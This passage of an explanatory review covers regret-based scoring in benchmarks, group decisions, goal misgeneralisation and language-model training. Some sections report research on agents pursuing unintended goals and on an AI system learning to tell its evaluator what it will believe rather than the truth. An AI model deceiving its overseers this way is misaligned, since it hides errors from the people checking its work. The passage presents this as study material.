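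The researchers described each agent by 51 percentiles of its scores, from the lowest (0th) to the median (50th). They didn't use the average, because it can hide complete failure on a few tasks, or the lowest score alone, because it can't show progress if even one task is impossible. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well at every percentile and strictly better at one or more, so some pairs had no winner. The researchers also used these percentiles to adjust the mix of training tasks, so the estimated optima influenced what the agents practised.

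In a later XLand project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), scores could exceed 1, either by chance or because the new agent was better than the one that set the standard. The project usually reported the 20th percentile of scores across games, so a value of 0.5 means the agent scored at least 0.5 on 80% of the games.

### Benchmarks that score against the best known result

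Tests of AI agents now use similar scores for practical work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. An agent's range score is 0% if it doesn't improve on the starting solution and 100% if it reaches a ceiling meant to represent what current technology can achieve.

Only six of the ceilings are exact answers, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set. Others are estimated engineering limits, results from reference solutions or targets that the task authors chose. Four go slightly beyond the best known result, including a building cost 0.37% below that of the best known design. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%. Cole and colleagues warn that some ceilings may be out of reach, so part of the remaining 45.4 points may be too. Cole and colleagues also cap scores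 at 100%, which makes it harder to notice when a ceiling is too low.

OR-License allows scores above 1. Its 31 problems come from paid consulting projects, and the reference for each is a solution that the original client accepted. If we count only the plans that met all the requirements, five of the eleven models beat the experts on average. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest of these averages, 101%, but it produced a usable plan only 63% of the time. When Wang and colleagues gave unusable plans a score of 0, no model matched the experts, and the best model, Grok 4.6, scored 87%. The averages that leave out unusable plans also cover a different set of problems for each model, so they don't show on their own which model is the best planner.

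*JANUS* (2026) gives the best existing method a score of 0.5, which leaves room for new records. *NatureBench* (2026) divides the gap between the agent's result and the best published one by the size of the published result. A positive score means the agent beat the record, and a missing or invalid submission scores −1. An agent whose prediction error is three times the record would therefore score −2, which is worse than submitting nothing.

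Records can also change after the test begins. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), language model agents found better factory schedules than the best published ones in three established problem families. Updating the reference after such a result lowers everyone else's score, but keeping the old one means a score of 1 no longer represents the best known solution.

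*PerfArena* (2026) ranks language models by the performance of their code. It divides each program's result, such as its running time, by the best result in a set fixed on 4 November 2026, so later models can't change earlier scores. All the reference programs came from the models in the test, so a program with a ratio of 1 matches the best result from that group, which may be far from the best achievable.

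*PerfArena* combines the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. This makes rankings less dependent on the reference. Suppose program A takes 2 seconds on one task and 5 on another, while B takes 4 and 3. If the reference times are 2 and 3 seconds, the ordinary average ratio is 1.33 for A and 1.5 for B, so A wins. If someone then solves the second task in 1 second, the averages become 3 and 2.5, and B wins, although neither program has changed. With the geometric mean, A wins both times (1.29 against 1.41, then 2.24 against 2.45), because a new reference multiplies both results by the same factor. This holds only if both programs solve the same tasks. *PerfArena* averages over the tasks that each model solves, so a new reference can still change its rankings.

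The low end of the scale can move too. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes *AIRS-Bench* as giving 0 to the worst result of any agent and 1 to the best public result. The benchmark first converts the distance from a perfect result to a logarithmic scale, so that reducing the error from 10% to 1% counts as much as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose the worst agent has 50% accuracy and the public record is 99%. An agent with 90% accuracy then scores 0.41. If an agent with 20% accuracy is added, that score rises to 0.47.

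### When the goal itself is uncertain

A designer who is unsure what a user wants can compare policies across possible reward functions instead of across tasks. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) considers a user whose rewards are known only to lie within certain bounds. The designer applies minimax regret to the reward functions within those bounds. If the chosen policy's largest regret is 3 points, no other policy can beat it by more than 3 points under any of those reward functions.

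The calculation also shows what to ask the user. Suppose a robot has time to clean one room, and the value to the user lies within these bounds:

| Room | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest regret if the robot cleans it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 12 | 14 | 15 − 12 = **3** |
| Study | 9 | 15 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Attic | 0 | 8 | 15 − 0 = 15 |

The robot should clean the kitchen. The attic's value is the most uncertain, but learning more about it wouldn't help because the attic can't be the best choice. Regan and Boutilier's method multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often the chosen policy, or the alternative that could beat it by the most, would collect that reward. The robot then asks about the reward with the largest product. Here, the chosen policy cleans the kitchen, with a gap of 2, and the alternative cleans the study, with a gap of 6, so the robot asks whether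 cleaning the study is worth at least 12, the midpoint of its bounds. If not, no room is better than the kitchen, and the largest regret falls to 0. If so, the robot switches to the study, with a largest regret of 2.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on random problems with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the method found a policy with no regret in fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions, and a nearly optimal one in fewer than 50. By the end, the gaps between the bounds on the rewards still added up to 68% of their original total. A simpler method that always asked about the widest gap cut the total to 16%, but it reduced regret more slowly. The robot therefore doesn't have to know the user's rewards precisely to act well.

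They also compared minimax regret with maximin, which aims directly for the best worst-case return. Except at the start, the regret-based method found policies with better worst-case returns than maximin did, because its questions had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered. In a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, its questions covered 12% of the 900 unknown rewards, while maximin's covered 68%. Calculating minimax regret exactly was practical only for small problems, but an approximation was usually within 10% of the exact value. The method assumes that users answer correctly.

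Minimax regret also assumes that all the possible reward functions use the same unit. Suppose X and Y from earlier are two goals the user might have, instead of two tasks. Minimax regret selects policy A, which earns nothing if the goal is Y, because the wrong policy could lose more points if the goal is X. This comparison is meaningless if the points for X and Y are in unrelated units. Regan and Boutilier suggest phrasing their questions as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, which puts one person's rewards on a common scale but doesn't make different people's rewards comparable.

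### Giving every user the same range

In standard decision theory, a person's utilities show which gambles they prefer. Adding a constant to all of someone's utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes none of these preferences, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Of the three scores, only the range score stays the same under either change.

*Relative utilitarianism* uses this score to make group decisions. It gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an assistant orders lunch for Ana and Ben:

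| Option | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Indian | 0.8 | 0.3 | **1.1** |
| Pizza | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ana's 0.8 means she finds Indian food exactly as good as an 80% chance of Thai and a 20% chance of pizza. The assistant orders Indian. Each person's regret on this scale is 1 minus their utility, so the rule also minimises the total regret.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for group choice. Arrow required a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each member ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens also let it depend on how strongly members prefer one to the other. Because the scale measures that strength against each person's best and worst options, adding a new option can change the group's ranking of the old ones, much as it can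 under minimax regret.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule another way. They start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under certain conditions, a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They add the condition that the group should be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on the 0 to 1 scale and everyone else is indifferent. One person's weighted gain must then equal the other's weighted loss, and since the unweighted gain and loss are equal, the weights must be equal too.

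The main objection is that two people's scores can span the same range even when one person has much more at stake. Suppose pizza makes Ana seriously ill, while Ben merely likes it a little more than Thai. If those are the only two options, each person's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the rule treats her illness and his mild preference as equally important.

Part of the problem is that the scale covers only a short menu. On a scale that covers everything that could happen to Ben, including serious illness, Thai and pizza would be almost equal. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends such wide scales for comparing moral theories. Rescaling for each decision treats every decision as equally important to every theory, and it can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But a wide scale is hard to use, because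 an assistant would have to know where a lunch falls among all the things that could happen to a person.

A wider scale still doesn't help if Ana feels everything more intensely than Ben does. Karni and Weymark accept that their rule treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". Following the economist Lionel Robbins, they defend this as an ethical principle because it prevents someone with extremely strong preferences from always getting their way. This is a good reason to give people equal influence, but it doesn't show that their stakes are equal. A designer who cares about the illness itself needs other information.

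Philosophers also disagree about whether any other comparison is possible. According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman argued in 1995 that well-being can't consist in satisfying preferences, because the only way to compare people's preferences is the 0 to 1 scale, which is unfair. Weintraub denies that the scale is the only way, and argues that Hausman's reasoning would also count against other plausible accounts of well-being.

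Giving everyone's scores the same range may not even give people equal influence. Suppose Ben scores five restaurants 1 and another five 0. Ana scores her favourite of the ten 1, the one she hates 0, four others 0.45 and the last four 0.55. In most choices, Ben's preference is at least ten times as strong as hers. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a more extreme case, in which Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can get, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

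The paper recommends giving everyone the same *variance*, the average squared distance of their utilities from the mean. That would more than double Ana's weight relative to Ben's, so his preference would usually be about five times as strong as hers. But variance depends on how the designer counts the options. If one restaurant opened an identical second branch, both variances would change but the ranges would stay the same. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes such sensitivity as a serious worry, and finds that giving everyone the same range has the best formal properties of the five methods it compares.

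None of the five prevents people from gaining by lying. Ben could claim to dislike Indian food as much as Thai, which would lower Indian food's total from 1.1 to 0.8. Thai and pizza would then tie for first, and if the assistant tossed a coin, Ben's expected score would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 while Ana's would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

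## Does training on high-regret tasks keep an agent on its intended goal?

An agent can become very good at its training tasks while learning a goal its designer didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

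This is *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from a loss of ability, such as running into enemies, and suspect that it is more dangerous because the agent can use all its skill to pursue the wrong goal. It can happen even when the reward is correct. In CoinRun, only the coin earned points, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from several other domains in which the designer's specification was also correct.

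The CoinRun agent went wrong because its training levels rewarded reaching the right-hand end as much as reaching the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. A designer who doesn't know which levels would help could hope that a regret-based generator will find them.

### The mouse that goes to the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies this idea with a mouse that earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is almost as good a policy as "go to the cheese". The two policies lead to different results only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

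A task is *telling* by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. It is not telling if every such policy is also optimal for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese walled off is not telling, wherever the cheese is, because no policy can reach it.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, telling mazes make up 0.5% of training, and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner loses at most 1 point in each telling maze and nothing in the others. Its average is at most 0.005 below the best, so training can stop with the mouse still heading for the corner. If 90% of the mazes it meets later are telling, and it loses 0.8 points in each, its average will be 0.72 below the best.

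The paper's first theorem shows that this can happen whenever the share of telling tasks in training is no larger than the tolerance. The proof constructs a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal in every task. In each telling task, it picks such behaviour with a loss of more than C under the right goal. In every other task, behaviour that is perfect for the wrong goal is by definition perfect for the right one too. The average loss in training is then at most α, the share of telling tasks. After training, the average loss is more than βC, where β is the new share of telling tasks.

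The second theorem covers training that minimises the largest regret and stops within 0.01 of the lowest achievable value. The mouse can see the whole maze, so one policy could take the shortest route to the cheese every time, and the lowest achievable value is 0. The trained mouse's regret is therefore at most 0.01 in every maze, and its average return is within 0.01 of the best achievable over any mix of these mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of almost 1 in some telling mazes, so this training can't produce one, however rare those mazes are.

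This proof doesn't depend on what the wrong goal is, so the designer doesn't have to know what the agent might learn by mistake or which tasks would reveal it. Conversely, a policy that stays within 0.01 of the best on every possible mix of tasks must have a regret of at most 0.01 on every task, because a mix can consist of a single task. If the generator only finds tasks whose regret is within 0.05 of the highest, the guarantee weakens from 0.01 to 0.06.

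The theorems favor training on high-regret tasks less strongly than they seem to. The first shows only that average-score training may produce the wrong goal. It is also much harder to get within 0.01 of the best achievable score in the worst maze than on average, so the same tolerance is a stricter requirement for regret-based training. With a tolerance of 0.001, average-score training would reject a mouse that loses 0.8 points in 0.5% of mazes too, because its average loss is 0.004. In practice, the better method is the one that gets the agent to a good policy with a reasonable amount of training.

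### Three small worlds

The researchers tested this in three worlds on 13 × 13 grids:

| World | What earns points | Most training tasks | Telling tasks | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish |
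| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up one key each | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

The researchers varied the share of telling tasks from 0.001% to 10% and compared domain randomisation with two replay methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. Each replay method used either an exact benchmark, which a program calculated from the map, or an estimated one, the highest return the agent had achieved in that task. In Keys and Chests, the program checked 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests.

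Domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until telling tasks made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents with the wrong goal still did well on ordinary tasks, and in telling mazes they were good at reaching the corner or the dish. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents with the intended goal when telling tasks made up 1% of training. ACCEL with an exact benchmark did so in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one telling task in 100,000.

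At that share, a full run of domain randomisation in one of the cheese worlds includes only about 16 telling mazes out of 1.6 million. ACCEL can make more by editing copies of the ones it finds. Its edits moved walls and the mouse's starting position but never the cheese, so an edited copy of a telling maze was nearly always telling too. With one exception, discussed below, the regret-based methods trained on telling tasks more often than random selection would have.

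Training for longer helped domain randomisation only a little. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The extra computation used by regret-based methods doesn't explain the difference, because their runs took only about twice as long as domain randomisation runs with the same number of steps.

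Some regret-based agents still missed the cheese in certain positions when the researchers moved it around a single maze. The Cheese on a Dish experiments also favoured the wrong goal, the dish, because the mouse's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input encoded each position once, every method was fairly robust, including domain randomisation. How often average-score training goes wrong therefore depends on which features are easy for the network to detect. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

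### Why ACCEL failed with keys and chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated benchmark did worse than domain randomisation. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of task, because it has either three keys or three chests. With ten chests in the maze, a mouse with a key soon runs into one, so its best return so far gets close to the best achievable. With only three chests, a mouse that spends its time collecting keys is unlikely to open all of them quickly by luck. Its best return stays low, and so does the estimated regret. These invented figures show the effect:

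| Task | Best achievable return | Agent's best so far | Agent's average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Telling | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A generator that uses the estimate ranks the ordinary task above the telling one, although the agent has much more to learn from the telling one. Robust PLR also overrates ordinary tasks, but it can only replay tasks that came up at random. ACCEL also makes edited copies of the tasks it overrates, and the researchers think this made its results worse. Domain randomisation still presents telling tasks at their original rate.

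The estimate probably worked better in the cheese worlds because one lucky run there is enough to set an accurate benchmark. In Keys and Chests, the agent would have to get lucky several times in one attempt. An agent with the wrong goal therefore gets too low a benchmark in the tasks that would correct that goal.

The paper argues that regret-based training should work better as AI systems improve, because more capable generators will be better at finding the rare tasks that reveal whether an agent has the intended goal. The failure in Keys and Chests suggests that better generators also need better benchmarks, since the more flexible generator did more harm when its score was wrong. Rutherford and colleagues found similar problems with regret estimates in their navigation tasks. Newer scores may help, but the experiments in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment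 Generation* measured how many tasks agents could solve, not whether they pursued the intended goal outside training.

### Why maximin can also permit the wrong goal

Maximin can select "go to the corner", even though a mouse that ignores the cheese in a telling maze earns 0, the lowest possible return. If the cheese is walled off in even one maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so all policies tie, as they did with the hopeless task in the earlier example. More generally, maximin gives the agent no reason to earn more in any task than the best achievable return in the task where that return is lowest.

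The problem depends on these unsolvable mazes. On a grid of this size, the shortest route to any reachable cheese takes at most 128 steps, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the best return in any solvable maze is at least 0.88. If every maze were solvable, a maximin policy would have to earn at least 0.88 in each one, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would not meet that standard.

The researchers also tried maximin training, using versions of robust PLR and ACCEL that searched for tasks with low returns. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the stored tasks in most runs, whereas about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner are unsolvable. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes. This experiment shows that maximin training can prevent an agent from learning at all, which is different from teaching it the wrong goal.

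### Telling tasks that the generator can't reach

The second theorem covers only tasks that the generator can produce. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in all the available training tasks, a training method that could output any fully capable agent may output one that pursues the wrong goal in other tasks. Minimising regret doesn't prevent this, because a fully capable agent with either goal has no regret in training.

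In some of the mouse experiments, the random training mazes included none that distinguished the intended goal from other goals. Robust PLR only replays random mazes, so it couldn't find any that did. Agents trained with ACCEL, which also edits mazes, learned the right goal when the edits could move the cheese. The designer therefore has to let the generator change the relevant feature, but doesn't have to know why it matters.

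This is easy for the position of a piece of cheese, but much harder for a feature that nobody has thought of. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. If a simulator can only draw yellow lines, the agent can't learn from its mazes whether colour or shape matters.

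The agent's behaviour then depends on its network and training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then gave them pairs of objects they hadn't been trained to choose between. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. The choices were also fairly consistent. When each object was given a single score, the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

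Brown and Young then trained some of the agents to reach a second object. Preferences from the first stage often persisted, even for features that the second object didn't have. This result may not apply to a generator that finds telling tasks late in training, when the mouse already prefers the corner. In Brown and Young's basic experiments, the second stage contained only one object, so an old preference didn't reduce the agent's reward. In a telling maze, going to the corner does lower the mouse's score. Their study didn't test regret-based training, so it doesn't show how much the order of tasks matters there.

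### When the reward is wrong

Finding a task that reveals whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal helps only if the task's reward is correct. If the same faulty reward function scores both the benchmark and the agent, regret measures how far the agent falls short of the wrong optimum.

Suppose a camera awards the mouse its point, and in one maze in 1,000 it mistakes a sponge for the cheese. A mouse that goes to the real cheese in that maze earns 0 when it could have earned 1 by going to the sponge, so its measured regret is 1 although its true regret is 0. Under average-score training, the mistake lowers the mouse's average score by only 0.001 points per maze, so the mouse has little reason to change its behaviour. A regret-based generator would keep choosing mazes with a sponge until the mouse learned to go to it. The theorem then guarantees behaviour the designer didn't want, because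 any policy with a measured regret of at most 0.01 in every maze must go to the sponge.

For some goals, the two assumptions conflict. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI system that answers questions and earns a reward when an evaluator thinks the answer is right. The developers want it to give its own best guess, but it could learn to say what the evaluator will believe. In one example, the system judges whether code is correct, and some bugs are too subtle for the human engineer who checks its answers to notice.

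If the system knows the right answers, answering correctly differs from saying what the evaluator believes only when the evaluator is wrong, and in those cases the wrong goal earns more reward. Training can't distinguish the two goals if the task generator avoids these cases, but seeking them out teaches the system to repeat the evaluator's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of both results. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will say what the evaluator believes. The system may still learn to do this even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. Developers could plant known bugs and reward the system for finding them, but this wouldn't determine what the system does about bugs that nobody knows about.

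*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in rare situations and suggests treating the intended goal as uncertain in those situations. One way to do this is to minimise the largest regret over several possible reward functions, as in the cleaning robot example above. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes something similar as future work, for cases where the designer doesn't know how closely the training reward correlates with the true one. The intended goal would still have to be among the reward functions considered.

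An agent can also learn from telling tasks without using their rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal after it first trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued to learn in test levels without any reward information. This method still needs access to telling levels, but it does not rely on a reward that might be wrong in them.

### How much harm can a small regret allow?

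Even with the right reward, a small regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that an agent can fall short of the best achievable result and still be useful, so regret alone doesn't distinguish a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They propose two other reference points. One is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the other, *orthogonal value*, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly worse than if it had not been deployed, while a catastrophe takes them much of the way to orthogonal value.

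The choice of scale affects what it means to guarantee a regret of at most 0.01. Suppose 1 is the best achievable outcome and 0 is the worst that a malicious agent could bring about. A world without the agent might score 0.998 on this scale, and a world arranged without regard for anything people value might score 0.99. An agent could then cause a catastrophe and still have a regret of only 0.01. If the designer instead kept the best outcome at 1 but set the score of the world arranged without regard for people's values to 0, the world without the agent would score 0.8, and a regret of at most 0.01 would guarantee an improvement on it. The mouse experiments can't test this kind of risk, because the worst outcome in them is that the mouse doesn't get the cheese.

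## How is regret used with language models and human preferences?

A program can often calculate the best achievable return in a maze, but usually not for a web page, a maths problem or a conversation. Researchers who use regret with language models therefore replace that benchmark with something they can measure, which may be another model's score, the model's own best answer, a perfect score, or a person's idea of what was possible.

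### Choosing the training text

A language model first learns to predict text from many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code. Its *loss* on a passage is high if it gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. A developer who has to decide how much text to take from each source could favour the sources with the highest loss, but no model can predict some kinds of text. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, instead use *excess loss*, which is the model's loss minus a reference model's loss on the same text. These invented figures show the difference:

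| Source | Model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial numbers | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Recipes | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Standard licence text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The serial numbers have the highest loss but no excess loss, because the reference model can't predict them either. Similarly, an agent has no regret in a maze with the goal sealed off, because no agent could reach it. The recipes are the only source that the reference model predicts better than the model does, which is evidence that the model could improve on them.

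DoReMi has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model. After each update, multiply each source's weight by e^(excess loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. In the example, the recipes' weight would double relative to the others.
3. Average these weights over the whole run and use them to mix the text for a much larger model.

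Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture of 22 data sources for training a model with 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the default mixture. It matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen. Choosing sources only by the model's own loss, or only by the reference model's, did not work as well.

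The benchmark here is a small model's performance, which may be far from the best achievable. If the reference model saw little text from a source, its loss on that source may be high, which makes the excess loss low even if a better model could learn a lot from it. Repeating the process with a reference model trained on the new mixture can help. On a dataset with eight sources, the mixture from the first round did about as well as equal shares of each source, and the mixture from the second round matched one that other researchers had tuned using the test tasks.

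Noise can also be counted as room to improve, because the calculation replaces negative differences with zero for each token (a word or part of a word). For example, if the model's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference's on half the tokens and 0.2 lower on the other half, the two models are equally good overall. The true excess loss is 0, but DoReMi calculates 0.1.

Making the small model larger didn't always produce a better mixture. The mixture from a 280-million-parameter model reduced the large model's average loss across the sources from 1.64 to 1.40, but the mixture from a 1-billion-parameter model reduced it only to 1.54. Xie and colleagues suspect that their method of adjusting the weights works less well in larger models.

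### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

Developers often continue training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses estimated regret to decide which prompts to train on.

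The eva method uses the best score among the model's answers to a prompt as the benchmark. It subtracts the worst score from this benchmark if it makes new prompts after each full round of training, or the average score if it makes them continuously. It then picks prompts with probability proportional to the difference and has a language model write variations on them.

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma 2 9B, a model that had already had one round of this training. The table gives its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with 500 difficult prompts, after another round with different ways of choosing which prompts to vary:

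| Choice of prompts to vary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 51.6% |
| All equally likely | 57.5% |
| Favour high variance of scores | 54.8% |
| Favour a large gap between best and average | 60.0% |
| Favour a large gap between best and worst | 60.1% |
| Favour a small gap between best and worst | 52.3% |

Ignoring regret still gave 5.9 points of the 8.5-point gain, so most of it came from the new prompts and the extra training. With 500 prompts, differences of two or three points could be partly due to chance. eva did about as well as training on new prompts written mostly by people (59.8%). On another test, AlpacaEval 2.0, its score rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%.

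eva treats the model that scores the answers as correct. If that model overrates one bad answer, the gap between best and worst grows, and eva produces more prompts of the kind that caused the mistake. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that new prompts may differ from those the scoring model was trained on, so it may need further training too.

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) instead choose questions by learnability, defined earlier as p(1 − p). At each step, the model tries each question in a pool eight times and trains on those with the highest learnability, usually a quarter of the pool. Foster and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the expected improvement from a small update is at most learnability times another factor, so a question with high learnability may still teach the model little.

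Foster and colleagues tested the method on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In one experiment with competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 21.8%, and the model reached the ordinary method's best result in 2.5 times fewer steps. The extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so reaching that result took about half the time. The method barely improved a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that learnability overrates questions that depend on luck.

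Foster and colleagues got good results with learnability, which is the variance of a right-or-wrong score, but variance worked badly in eva. The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the results don't directly contradict each other. One possible reason for the difference is that eva picks prompts in proportion to the measure. A prompt with twice the spread of scores is twice as likely to be picked if the measure is the gap, but four times as likely if it is the variance, so a few prompts with unusually scattered scores may dominate the selection when variance is used.

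The measures also differ when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose every question is solvable and the model answers each one eight times. These are the average scores:

| Model's success rate | True regret | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
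| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The gap between best and average is close to true regret if the model solves a question at least half the time, but far too low if the model rarely solves it. The gap between best and worst is the same for a question the model solves 5% of the time as for one it solves 95% of the time, so it behaves more like learnability than regret.

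### New problems matter more than better selection

*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the gap between the best and average scores on problems with right-or-wrong answers. If the model has solved a problem at least once, its regret is 1 minus its success rate on that problem. Otherwise, its regret is 0. The problems come from programs that can generate endless puzzles. For example, one program generates questions about the exact probability of a result when rolling several dice, with settings for the number of dice and sides.

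The method averages the regret over recent problems from each setting, trains mostly on settings where it is high, and makes small random changes to them. These are the results on the dice problems for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, all equally likely | 31.9% |
| Fixed set, chosen by regret | 31.2% |
| Random changes, without using regret | 47.1% |
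| Random changes to high-regret settings | 62.5% |
| Full method, which also tries entirely new settings | 71.8% |

Regret helped when it guided the search for new settings, but not when the settings were fixed, because the model soon stopped improving on those. The gap between 47.1% and 62.5% somewhat overstates the effect of regret, because the 62.5% method also changed settings more often when the model solved only some of their problems.

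The advantage was smaller on other tasks. After 200 steps, the full method reached 50.9% on an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 44.7% for the best alternative. In Sokoban it reached 45.2%, compared with 41.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. The method also requires a program that can generate problems and check the answers, which many tasks don't have.

### Why subtracting the group average isn't regret

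Many reinforcement learning methods for language models compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a model answers a question correctly in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so before the division each right answer scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. A regret-based score would instead subtract the best achievable reward, which is 1 if the question is solvable, so each right answer would score 0 and each wrong one −1.

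The group average estimates how well the model does now, while regret requires an estimate of how well it could have done. The GRPO scores for a prompt always add up to zero, however well the model did. If all eight answers are wrong, every GRPO score is 0, but the model's regret is 1.

Replacing the group average with the best achievable score would barely change what the model learns from a single prompt, because right answers would still score 1 point more than wrong ones. Over many updates, the choice between the two mainly affects how noisy the training is. The choice matters when a designer compares prompts, because the best achievable score may differ between them.

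### Wasted reasoning

Language models can write out long reasoning before they answer. If training rewards only the final answer, a model that finds the solution quickly gets the same reward as one that first writes pages of unproductive reasoning. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses cumulative regret to measure this waste. The researchers divide the reasoning into stages, stop the model after each one and make it answer immediately. The regret at that point is the best achievable chance of success with the same number of stages, minus the model's chance. Cumulative regret is the sum of these differences.

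The following invented attempts both end with the right answer. Regret is measured against a perfect score at every stage.

| Attempt | Chance after stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
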